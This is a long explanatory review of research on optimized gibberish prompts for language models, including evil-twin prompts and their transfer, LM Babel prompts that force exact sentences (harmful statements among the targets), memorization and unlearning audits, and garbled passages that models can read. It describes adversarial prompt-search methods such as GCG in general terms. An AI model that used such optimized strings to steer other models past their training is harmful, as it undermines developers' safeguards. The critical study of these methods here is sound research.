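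That last result is hard to explain if the twins are specific to Vicuna, but it makes sense if Gemini Pro was better at inferring what a badly damaged sentence had meant. Warm-start twins contain many clues to the original meaning. The one for "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI" contains "problem", "To use" and something close to "caused". It also has "AJ" where one would expect "AI", and the beginning of the Russian word for "which". The twin of a request for a unique way to make tea ends in "making tea?" At least two of the warm starts in the full list returned GPT-4's readable question essentially unchanged, and these would transfer to any competent model.

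Recent work on factual questions also finds leftover readable words. Nando Tezoh and colleagues print a string found from a warm start that includes "scoreboard racing driver" between scraps of computer code, with the intended answer, Sebastian Vettel, beside it. They also print four examples of plain GCG from random tokens, where fewer readable words survive, and only one has the intended answer beside it. These examples suggest that the readable parts matter, though four are too few to establish a rate.

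The transfer results would be easier to interpret if the team had also tested twins found from arbitrary tokens, which contain fewer English phrases, and asked people to answer the same 100 twins. Rating each model's replies to the original instructions would also have helped, since a model that answers some of them badly would lose points even with perfect transfer. In the same experiment, GPT-4 supplied the starting guesses, was one of the models tested and acted as the judge.

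Vicuna and the Llama 2 models often gave a partly correct reply and seldom a useless one, while GPT-4 and the Claude models mostly either succeeded or failed outright. One possible reason is that the commercial models more often said they couldn't understand the message or asked what the user meant, replies that would presumably be rated 1. If so, Claude 3 Haiku's 59 failures partly reflect caution about strange input, which its makers might well consider the better behaviour.

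### Larger and smaller models

Gemini Pro and Vicuna differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them can't isolate what helps a twin transfer. The Pythia models are better suited to this. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and all of them trained on the same data in the same order. Melamed and colleagues took 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a dataset of everyday situations, and searched for a twin of each on seven Pythia models, starting from arbitrary tokens. They then measured every twin on all seven. Three of the sizes illustrate the pattern, with average divergences in nats:

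| Model used in the search | Tested on 70M | Tested on 1B | Tested on 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.3 | 26.8 | 28.5 |
| 1B | 17.0 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| 6.9B | 18.0 | 22.7 | 19.7 |

The team measures transfer by dividing a twin's divergence on the new model by its divergence on the model used in the search. Twins from large models transfer to small ones better than twins from small models transfer to large ones. Moving twins from the 6.9B model to the 70M model lowers their average divergence from 19.7 to 18.0, while moving twins from the 70M model to the 6.9B model more than doubles their average divergence.

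But divergences are generally lower on the small models, whichever model the twin came from, and the ratio doesn't separate this from transfer. A fairer comparison is between twins from another model and twins optimized on the model being tested. Twins from the 6.9B model are 4.7 nats worse on the 70M model than the 70M model's own twins, and twins from the 70M model are 8.7 nats worse on the 6.9B model than the 6.9B model's own. By this measure, twins from the larger model still transfer better, but by a smaller margin. Between the 1B and 6.9B models, the order reverses. Twins from the 1B model are 1.9 nats worse on the 6.9B model than its own twins, while twins from the 6.9B model are 4.7 nats worse on the 1B model. Across all the results, only the smallest models' twins transfer to larger models clearly worse than larger models' twins transfer to smaller ones.

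All of these twins also match their original sentences only loosely. On the 6.9B model, the average twin optimized for it makes a typical continuation hundreds of millions of times less probable than the original sentence does. The experiment therefore measures how well loose matches transfer to other models, and closer matches may behave differently.

### What marks the prompts that transfer

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish gibberish prompts that work across models from those that don't. They studied a simpler task, in which a model completes a fact, such as Dante's place of birth, with one word. They used AutoPrompt, the gradient-guided predecessor of GCG, to search for a five-token prompt for each of 41 relations, then tested the prompts on 15 language models.

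On the model used in the search, these prompts produced correct answers 32.6 percent of the time on average, against 22.0 percent for prompts written by people. They often lost much of their accuracy on other models. Prompts optimized on BERT-base, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored 50.1 percent on that model and 47.0 percent on the larger BERT, but 32.3 percent on T5-large, which has a different design, and 4.7 percent on the smallest GPT-2. Prompts optimized on larger models tended to lose more accuracy, which is further reason to doubt that gibberish from larger models transfers better.

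Rakotonirina and colleagues then split the search between two models, with BERT-base proposing candidate tokens and T5-large choosing among them. Average accuracy over the 15 models rose from 26.9 to 29.5 percent. On T5-large itself, the mixed prompts scored 44.5 percent, compared with 42.0 percent for prompts from a search on T5-large alone. The new average is still only 2.6 points above the 26.9 percent that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score. Mixing failed with other pairs. When T5-large proposed the tokens and a GPT-2 model chose, the average was 16.0 percent, lower than either model achieved alone.

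The team compared the portable BERT–T5 prompts with the BERT-only ones on four properties:

- **Similarity to human prompts.** The team expected portable prompts to be closer in meaning to the human-written ones. They were less close.
- **Real English words.** The share was 86.0 percent in the portable prompts and 81.7 in the others. Models cut text into tokens differently, so an accidental compound such as "slalomgraphers" may reach each model in different pieces, while a common word is more likely to stay whole. But prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 had an even higher share, 88.6 percent, and hardly transferred better than BERT's own.
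- **Word order.** After the team shuffled the tokens, the portable prompts kept 27.9 percent of their accuracy and the BERT-only prompts 23.0 percent.
- **Even spread of information.** Deleting the last token hurt the portable prompts less, though in both sets the end of the prompt mattered most.

The result on word order is weaker than it appears. Shuffling reduced both sets of prompts to 11.5 percent accuracy. The portable prompts kept a larger share of their accuracy only because they started lower on BERT-base, at 41.1 percent instead of 50.1. Prompts from T5-large alone were the least sensitive to word order, yet they transferred poorly. The team acknowledges that none of these properties has a proven causal link to transfer. The English-word result is probably the most useful of the four because it has a plausible mechanism.

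Across the six search set-ups, the prompts that worked best on their own model were also the closest in meaning to the human-written prompts, with a correlation above 0.9. This may be further evidence that models treat these strings as meaningful. The correlation rests on only six points, but its direction is consistent with the evil twins that recovered "Five" and "common".

### Evidence from newer models

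All the models in these transfer experiments date from early 2024 or before, and newer models have replaced them. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) ran the evil-twin search on 17 small open models, most of them from newer families such as Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SmolLM2. For each model, they used 1,200 prompts from four datasets, stopped a search early if the divergence fell to 5 nats, and kept only the twins with a divergence of 10 nats or less.

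Their counts give a success rate over many models, which the 2024 study lacks. About 77 percent of all the searches reached the threshold. The rate was 96 percent for the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat training, and 44 percent for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Chat training had no consistent effect. It raised the rate to 90 percent for that Qwen model but lowered it for both sizes of Llama 3.2. The threshold is loose, since a divergence of 10 nats makes a typical answer about 22,000 times less probable, and the rates also depend on how long the answers are. Still, evil twins are common in models newer than Vicuna.

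The 2025 study leaves to future work the question of whether they transfer between such models. Nando Tezoh and colleagues, writing in August 2026, didn't test their prompts on other models either. The two main explanations of transfer imply different results for the large chat models of 2025 and 2026. If twins work because of their surviving words, these models should answer them more often than GPT-4 did, since newer models are better at reconstructing damaged text. If twins depend on statistical patterns that Vicuna shared with other models of its time, transfer should have declined. A test would also have to count requests for clarification separately from wrong answers, because newer models often recognise when a message is unreadable.

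## Gibberish that makes a model write a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou, unlike the evil-twin team, tried to make a chat model write a specific sentence word for word. They called the resulting prompts LM Babel. One ends in "English these numbers considerable Representatives your expectation", and Vicuna-7B answered it with "Are these numbers consistent with your expectations."

The team collected 800 target texts, 200 from each of four sources. Three of the sources were the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines and the opening sentences of corporate emails. The fourth was a set of harmful statements, which proved no harder to elicit than the harmless texts. For every target and each of four chat models, the GCG search started from 20 exclamation marks and took about half an hour on a data-centre chip. The team then gave the finished prompt to the model, had it pick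 its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and counted a success if the output contained the exact target. The success rates for the harmless texts were:

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

At least two of the paper's printed successes are not exact matches. For the target "Let me know if you have questions", the model wrote "Let me know if you have any questions". The true exact-match rates may therefore be slightly lower. Including outputs with a similar meaning would raise the rates, for example from 66 to 80 percent for Vicuna-7B on Wikipedia. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna is easier to steer because its makers trained it heavily to be helpful, but they did not test this.

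### What makes a sentence easy to elicit

Short targets are much easier than long ones. With the 7B models, the search succeeded on targets of up to 10 tokens 91 percent of the time for Vicuna and 71 percent for Llama 2. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20 percent for Vicuna and below 10 percent for Llama 2. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the rate for Llama 2 7B from 40 to 67 percent on Wikipedia and from 29 to 47 percent on headlines.

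Longer targets are harder to produce because every token has to be the model's first choice, and one wrong token changes the text that all the later ones depend on. If each token had a 95 percent chance of being right, a 10-token target would succeed 60 percent of the time and a 25-token target 28 percent. Cherepanova and Zou add that the gibberish probably influences the first few tokens most, since the model's own output makes up a growing share of the context after that.

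This also explains why likely text is easier to elicit. Once a predictable sentence has begun, the model would produce most of its words anyway, so the prompt only has to determine the rest. In one failed search, the target text described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna-7B wrote the stock phrases correctly but credited the album to the "post-hardcore band Glintshake".

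The search did best on the sources with the most predictable text, which fits this pattern. But there were only four sources, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual sentences. Their better evidence is that the search succeeded less than 3 percent of the time on targets made of random tokens.

A rough calculation shows how much more information a prompt must convey to produce random text than to produce an ordinary sentence. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys about 15 bits, so a 20-token prompt can convey at most about 300 bits. A random 20-token target requires all 300. An ordinary sentence of the same length requires only about 118, if it is as predictable as the natural prompts that Cherepanova and Zou measured at 4.1 nats per token. An ideal code could fit that sentence into eight tokens, because the model's predictions would supply the rest.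 Babel prompts are far from an ideal code, but many more of them are likely to work for a predictable sentence than for a random string, so the search has a better chance of finding one.

### Forcing a single token

*What's the Magic Word?* avoids the problem of length by targeting only one token. Its experiments start from a Wikipedia excerpt of 8 to 32 tokens and search for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that, when placed before the excerpt, makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The paper borrows its terms from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems, and calls the outputs that permitted prompts can produce the "reachable set".

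On all three models tested (Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B), the token that actually came next in Wikipedia was reachable at least 97 percent of the time. Tokens among the model's own 75 most likely were reachable 85 to 89 percent of the time. For tokens drawn evenly from the full range, from most to least likely, the rate was 46 percent on Falcon-7B, the only model given this test. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

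These figures fit the results for whole sentences. If each token of a random string had a 46 percent chance of success, a five-token string would succeed about 2 percent of the time, close to the rate Cherepanova and Zou found. The comparison is rough, because the models and prompt lengths differ and one prompt has to produce all five tokens.

A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, so all these rates are lower bounds. *What's the Magic Word?* also proves a limit in the other direction, for a single attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens influence one another. A desired output is out of reach for any prompt of k tokens if

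‖Y⊥‖ > k × γ

Here Y⊥ is the part of the layer's output that the fixed text pushes away from the desired direction, and γ limits how much each prompt token can correct it. Longer prompts can therefore correct a larger Y⊥. The theorem doesn't cover a complete model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

A survey, *When control meets large language models* (2026), uses the same framework. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply control theory to ordinary prompts in a dialogue and find weaker control. They test whether a user can bring a model to every desired value of some property, such as the formality of its text, from any starting point. Models seldom passed, even on simple tasks. The two findings are compatible because a search needs only one string that works, whereas a user needs plain instructions to work reliably.

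### Asking the model to repeat the sentence

Cherepanova and Zou compared their gibberish with a plain request, which was "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target sentence. They measured how probable each prompt made the target. Llama 2 gave the target a higher probability after the gibberish in all eight comparisons, across two model sizes and four sources of text. Vicuna gave it a higher probability after the plain request in seven of eight.

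The paper labels its measurements as perplexities, but many are below 1, the lowest value perplexity can take, so they must be logarithms. For Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia sentences, the printed values are 0.60 after gibberish and 1.9 after the plain request, which convert to perplexities of about 1.8 and 6.7. A typical token of the target therefore had a probability of about 55 percent after gibberish and 15 percent after the request.

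Llama 2's chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure!" before doing what the user asked. This habit is a likelier explanation for the result than the models understanding gibberish better than a simple instruction. The measurement requires the target to start at once, so when a simple instruction triggers the opening phrase, the target's first token becomes very improbable and worsens the average for the whole sentence. The search selects gibberish prompts that suppress this opening. Measuring the probability of the target after the model's opening phrase would show how much of the gap remains.

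### When the prompt is shorter than the sentence

A model that can repeat a sentence on request hasn't necessarily memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "cat" over and over because the prompt was "repeat cat 1000 times". Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that rules out plain copying. They count a training text as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model write it exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio is

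ACR = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

In the paper's opening example, the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" produces the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question." The ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens is 3, and anything above 1 counts as memorized. To look for the shortest prompt, the team starts GCG with five tokens, removes one after each success and adds five after each failure. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low.

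On Pythia-1.4B, 47 percent of 100 famous quotations passed the test, compared with 11 percent after ChatGPT paraphrased them. The team found no passing prompts for news sentences published after the model's training, or for 100 strings of random tokens. They conclude that optimized prompts can elicit any output, but that only training text can be elicited by a prompt shorter than the text itself.

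The random strings provide almost no support for this conclusion. Each prompt has only one greedy output, and because Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as shorter prompts. So at most about one random string in 50,000 could pass, whatever the model had memorized. The news sentences are a real test, because ordinary text is predictable enough that a shorter prompt could exist. The paraphrases complicate the team's claim, because either some of them kept most of the famous wording or a short prompt can produce sentences that the model never saw.

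Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, looked for a clear counterexample. They chose a sentence the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Llama 2 13B was trained. A 22-token prompt made the model write the 23-token sentence, a ratio of output to prompt tokens of 1.05. The same procedure gave a ratio of 1.21 for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

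This counterexample is weaker than it looks because Cooper and colleagues relaxed the definition of success. They accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities was at least 0.9. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only a 9 percent chance of the complete sentence (0.9²³). The original test requires greedy decoding to produce the sentence, which this threshold doesn't guarantee.

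They made the change because the code that Schwarzschild and colleagues released can mark a prompt as successful even though the model doesn't produce the target when it writes the text. This happened in 11 of 16 runs. The code supplies the correct earlier tokens and checks whether the model's first choice matches the target at each position. Generating the text one token at a time involves slightly different rounding, which can change the output because the search stops at the first prompt that passes, even if only barely. Cooper and colleagues don't know whether this affected the published results.

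### A message or a key

A gibberish prompt might work as a message that conveys the sentence's content in a damaged form, or as a key that releases text the model already stores. Some prompts are clearly close to keys. Schwarzschild and colleagues added the two tokens "Iron imper" to the request "Give me a famous quote." Llama 2 7B replied with a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". The prompt does supply the first letters with "imper", but two tokens can distinguish only about a billion possibilities, far too few to spell out such a sentence, so most of it must have come from the model.

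The Brunson prompt looks much more like a message. It includes "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", which all appear in its target, while the Gretzky prompt shares no words with its target. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each token it takes from the target. Even a small penalty would lower the Brunson ratio below 1 without affecting the Gretzky ratio.

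One Babel prompt, for a headline about a crack in a wall at Manchester Airport, contains the words "Liverpool Gazette". After writing the headline, Llama 2 7B added that the story was "according to the Liverpool Gazette". The target doesn't mention a newspaper, so the model evidently treated those words as information. But changing a single token disables most Babel prompts, which is easier to explain if they work like keys that must match exactly. Many prompts probably combine the two, with recognizable words that set the topic and other tokens that push the model toward the exact wording.

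### Text that a model was supposed to forget

The distinction matters for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular content from a model. Cherepanova and Zou tested a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 60 short texts about the series, the success rate was 66 percent for the original model and 36 percent after unlearning. They concluded only that unlearning had made the text harder to elicit. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a much smaller drop with their compression test on Harry Potter text, from 57 to 50 percent, and concluded that the unlearned model still contained the material.

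Getting a model to write a sentence about Harry Potter doesn't prove that it remembers the books. Several of the 60 supposed facts are wrong, including that Hermione's cat is white and named Snowy and that Harry's wand is made of oak, so a model that writes those sentences isn't recalling the novels. The target sentences also became less predictable after unlearning, which could account for the lower success rate whether or not the model had lost any stored facts.

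Neither team ran its Harry Potter test on a model that had never seen the books. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with invented author biographies and soft prompts, whose vectors don't have to correspond to real tokens. Llama 2 models that had learned the biographies needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to produce the answers, compared with 3.06 to 3.40 for models that had then unlearned them and 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen them. The differences were not statistically significant. A single soft token could also produce a random string of 150 characters. Such a string contains about 980 bits and a real token can convey only 15, so the soft token must have carried the string itself.

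*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, can produce any output vectors if given the right input vectors, for almost any setting of its weights. Each block adds a correction of limited size to its input, so a suitable input exists for every desired output. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result by getting GPT-2, a 2019 model, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The proof doesn't extend to real tokens, which are limited to a fixed set of vectors.

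Chen and colleagues think prompts made from real tokens may be better suited to checking unlearning because real tokens are so much more limited, although it is unclear whether a search could recover specific long passages. Cooper and colleagues argue that any such check should also be run on similar text that the model can't have seen, and that only a score higher than the one for unseen text should count as evidence of memorization. The score for unseen text can be substantial even without optimized prompts. When they gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it completed the next 10 tokens exactly for unseen passages about 24 percent as often as for passages in its training data.

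## Garbled passages that models can read and learn from

A prompt that makes a model write one chosen sentence may simply trigger that output without conveying any meaning. A stronger test is whether a model can use the contents of a garbled passage, for example to answer questions about them. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They use the term "unnatural language" for garbled versions of a passage from which models can recover the original. They argue that such text contains features that many models share, and that models can even learn to follow instructions from it.

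### Text that translates back

The search looks for a string x that leads several models to reproduce the original passage S when a prompt asks them to translate x into ordinary language:

S′ = the x that maximizes Σ_M Σ_t ln P_M(S | x, t)

Here M runs over the two models in the search, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, and t runs over the requests for a translation. Adding the models' log-probabilities favors strings that work on both. Suppose one candidate gives the passage a log-probability of −2 under Mistral and −12 under Vicuna, while another gives it −5 under each. The totals are −14 and −10, so the search keeps the second candidate, which both models translate moderately well.

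The search starts from the passage's own words in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. It then works much like GCG, except that each model proposes one-token swaps and both models score every candidate. Removing an important word usually makes the passage harder to recover, so the algorithm tends to keep those words and replace the exclamation marks and less useful words.

In one example, "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" became a jumble of computer code and word fragments that includes "priceungeureau got sich last" and "%}20% durch" ("durch" is German for "through" or "by"). The company's name and the words "stock", "week" and "Inc." also appear. The main word missing is "increased".

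When Duan and colleagues asked for translations, they got the exact original back for 56 percent of short factual passages and 66 percent of arithmetic problems. They also had a model judge whether the meanings matched, and it judged that they did for 86 percent of the passages and 65 percent of the arithmetic problems. The judging model evidently made some mistakes, because an exact copy always has the same meaning, so the arithmetic figure should be at least 66 percent.

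### Questions about garbled passages

To keep models from answering from memory, the team had GPT-3.5 invent 1,000 short facts about companies and people that don't exist, then chose 100 varied ones for a dataset called SynContextQA. The questions were in plain English, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right keywords. For a fact about a company called EcoGardens, one question was which company had launched a new sustainable packaging initiative. A second dataset, SimGSM8K, contains 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Solving them takes several steps, and the answers can't be copied from the passage.

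The right baseline is the text the search starts from, which has the same words shuffled and symbols inserted, because models can already answer many questions from it. The averages below cover the five models not used in the search: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Model and test | Natural | Garbled | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-model average, invented facts | 98% | 80% | 54% |
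| Five-model average, arithmetic | 88% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 95% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama-3-70B, arithmetic | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search), arithmetic | 63% | 20% | 12% |

Shuffling the words lowered the five models' scores by 44 points on invented facts, and the search recovered 26 of those points. On arithmetic, shuffling lowered scores by 61 points, and the search recovered 27. The garbled passages are clearly more useful than the shuffled ones, but the models could have answered more than half of the factual questions from the shuffled words alone.

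Llama-3-70B solved 75 percent of the garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 42 percent for Mistral and 20 percent for Vicuna. Llama is better at arithmetic in general, but it also kept a larger share of its score on natural text. This is good evidence that the strings work as damaged text, which a stronger model is better at reconstructing. If they worked because they were fitted to Mistral and Vicuna, those two models should have done best.

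The factual questions are a weak test of reading. The question about EcoGardens already contains most of the fact, so a model only has to pick out the company's name from the string. Duan and colleagues created the arithmetic test for this reason.

The results also depend on the format of the conversation. In another version of the test, the model received the passage first, replied "OK, got it" and then received the question. Average arithmetic scores in this version were 51 percent for garbled passages and 33 percent for shuffled ones, which reduced the search's advantage from 27 points to 18.

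Models can read this kind of text without chat training. The base version of Llama-3-8B, with eight ordinary worked examples in its prompt, solved 42 percent of the garbled problems and 87 percent of the natural ones.

### The words that survive

One of the arithmetic problems begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version keeps every distinct word and number in this sentence, but mixes them with scraps such as "algebra dinner!" and "WriteStatus". It loses their order, so it no longer shows what each number counts. The correct total is 7 × 5 + 14, or 49 arms, but the same numbers could describe five animals with 14 arms each and one with 7, which would make 77. Knowing that most starfish have five arms helps identify the correct reading.

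NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the lead researchers' university, describes such strings as having "no recognizable words", but the examples it prints, including the starfish problem, contain some. The article also gives the models' accuracy on arithmetic as 61.6 percent. Their accuracy was 54 percent, which is 61.6 percent of their accuracy on natural text.

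Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the strings inevitably contain words from the original. They report much worse results when they started the search without those words and barred them as replacements, but they give no figures. This suggests that the surviving words convey most of the content. But the test is harsh for invented facts, because a made-up name such as EcoGardens has no synonym, so a string can hardly convey it without spelling it out.

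Ordinary words are easier to replace, and the search sometimes found substitutes. The garbled version of the EcoGardens sentence has "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", close to a German word for packaging material. These examples show that the search can replace a word and keep its meaning, though a person who knows the languages could understand them too. The same string contains "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse", which may be there to prompt the model to translate. In that case, they would add no information about the company.

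Duan and colleagues also compared their strings with shortened originals, which kept only the tokens that most influenced a model's output. Llama-3-70B solved 75 percent of the garbled problems, but only 24 percent of the shortened ones when 70 percent of the tokens remained. They take this as evidence that garbling preserves a hidden structure that models rely on. But the shortened starfish problem is missing the number 14, so nobody could solve it. The model may do better on the garbled version simply because that version still contains all the numbers. A fairer comparison would leave the garbled passage's surviving words in place and replace everything else with random tokens.

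### How well people read such text

Duan and colleagues didn't test human readers, but Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, using a related kind of text that requires no search. They asked a model to compress a passage for another model, without regard for human readers, and encouraged it to mix languages, symbols and emoji. They call the result BabelTele. For example, a compressed court judgment uses π for one of the parties and combines Chinese names with clipped English such as "paid mgt fee".

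The compressed text is very unlike ordinary prose. Its average perplexity under Llama-3-8B was 177, compared with 9.6 for the original passages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed versions than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed highly accurate. The comparison used only 30 questions about ten passages, and Gemini had an advantage because it had written the compressed versions.

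Tests on other models give better evidence that the text is widely readable. Six models kept 96 to 99.5 percent of their usual accuracy on questions about long documents when GPT-5.4 had compressed the passages, and 74 to 81 percent when Kimi had. A model may also need more reasoning to reach the same answer. DeepSeek averaged 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original passages, 628 with those compressed by Claude and 2,493 with those compressed by Kimi.

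BabelTele shows that text can be much harder for people to read than for models, even when it contains no hidden code. Its abbreviations and foreign words have meanings that people gave them, but few readers know all of them or can decode them quickly. The same may be true of much of the useful content in the garbled passages.

### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from garbled text. They used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and garbled the instructions but not the answers. The original instructions were too long for the search, so GPT-4 shortened them first. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on the shortened instructions in natural language.

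The team compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model picks the better of two replies and the score is corrected for any preference for longer ones. An even match would give 50 percent. The versions trained on garbled instructions won 49.78 percent of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 52.22 percent for Llama-3-70B.

These close results don't prove that the models learned much from the garbled instructions, because they also trained on 1,000 good answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the LIMA answers alone, leaving the instruction empty. Llama 2 7B trained this way won 43.3 percent of comparisons with a version trained on both instructions and answers, while the model without either kind of training won 2.4 percent. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained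 Language Models* (2024) also found that models trained only on answers could follow instructions.

Hewitt and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Before such training, Llama 2 7B already gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to a different instruction about 80 percent of the time. The model mainly needed to learn to write answers, which it could do from examples of answers alone.

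Duan and colleagues included empty instructions as a control, along with instructions made of random tokens. The table gives overall scores on MixEval, a test that combines questions from many other benchmarks:

| Model | Natural | Garbled | Empty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

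Gemma scored only 0.023 higher with garbled instructions than with empty ones, so the text of the instructions may have contributed little. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best after training with empty instructions. The main evidence for the paper's claim is the larger Llama, which scored 0.117 higher with garbled instructions than with empty ones. The paper doesn't explain why leaving out the instructions hurt this model so much more than the others, and it gives no margins of error for these scores.

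A control with shuffled instructions would show whether the search added anything beyond the surviving words. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tried this kind of training with a different dataset in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. After training on instructions with all the words in random order, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3 percent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 58.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 percent after training on the original instructions. These differences are within normal variation, so shuffling did no visible harm.

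But the untrained model had already scored 65.8 percent on the reasoning tasks, so that benchmark is a weak measure of what the model learned from instructions. Alajrami and colleagues also left the material accompanying each instruction intact, and a model may often be able to infer the task from that.

Duan and colleagues found clearer evidence that models can learn from garbled text in an experiment with arithmetic problems. They garbled 1,333 GSM8K training problems and paired each with several worked answers, making 14,886 examples. They tested four models on 654 new garbled problems. Average accuracy was 31.8 percent after training on garbled problems, 20.6 percent after training on natural ones, 14.5 percent after training on empty ones and 11.9 percent after training on random tokens. Since the test strings were new, the models must have learned something general about reading garbled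 text.

The models may have learned to ignore stray code and match numbers with nouns, which would help with any damaged text. Training on shuffled problems with symbols inserted would show whether they had learned anything specific to the search's output. Duan and colleagues also report that garbled GSM8K problems were worse for training than natural ones, which limits the claim that garbled text is as good for training as natural text. They suspect that the problems are too long for the search to garble well.

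### Bugs or features

The paper's title alludes to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a study of image classifiers by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these errors come from real patterns in the training images that help predict the right label but are invisible to people. Researchers had previously tended to regard the errors as flaws in the models.

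They call a pattern, or feature, f useful if it tends to agree with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ above zero

A feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ above zero

If a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.3, but a tiny change to any image can lower that agreement by 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. A classifier that maximizes accuracy on ordinary images will still rely on it.

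In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each image, chose a new class at random and changed the image slightly until a classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled it with the new class, so a picture that people would see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It couldn't have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that occur in real pictures of cats.

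The parallel with garbled text holds in some respects: in both cases, models respond to something that people overlook or can't interpret, the effect transfers between models, and training on the strange material produces a capable model. But Ilyas and colleagues made the visible content useless for learning the new labels. The garbled passages still contain visible words that point to the right answer, and the training examples also include ordinary, readable answers. The experiments by Duan and colleagues therefore don't show that the models learned from features people don't perceive.

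Even for images, the choice between bugs and features is too simple. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same classifier from different random starting points. They counted an adversarial image as a bug if it fooled one copy but hardly affected the others. Very small changes to an image often produced bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited features that the copies shared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose another explanation, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere.

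The garbled passages look more like features than bugs under Crawford and colleagues' test, because they work on models that played no part in the search. But the word "starfish" also works on every model. Transfer is good evidence that the effect isn't a quirk of one model, but it can't show whether a passage works because of a hidden feature or because a readable word survived in it.

A closer analogue of the 2019 experiment would use passages whose readable words suggest one fact while the optimized tokens lead models to recover another. If new models learned the second fact from such passages, the readable words couldn't explain what they learned.

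## Meaningless or irrelevant text that improves task scores

A gibberish prompt can be useful even if it doesn't encode a message. Many benchmarks use the same prompt with hundreds of questions and measure the share of right answers. The questions provide the content, so the prompt only has to change the model's behaviour in a way that improves accuracy on average.

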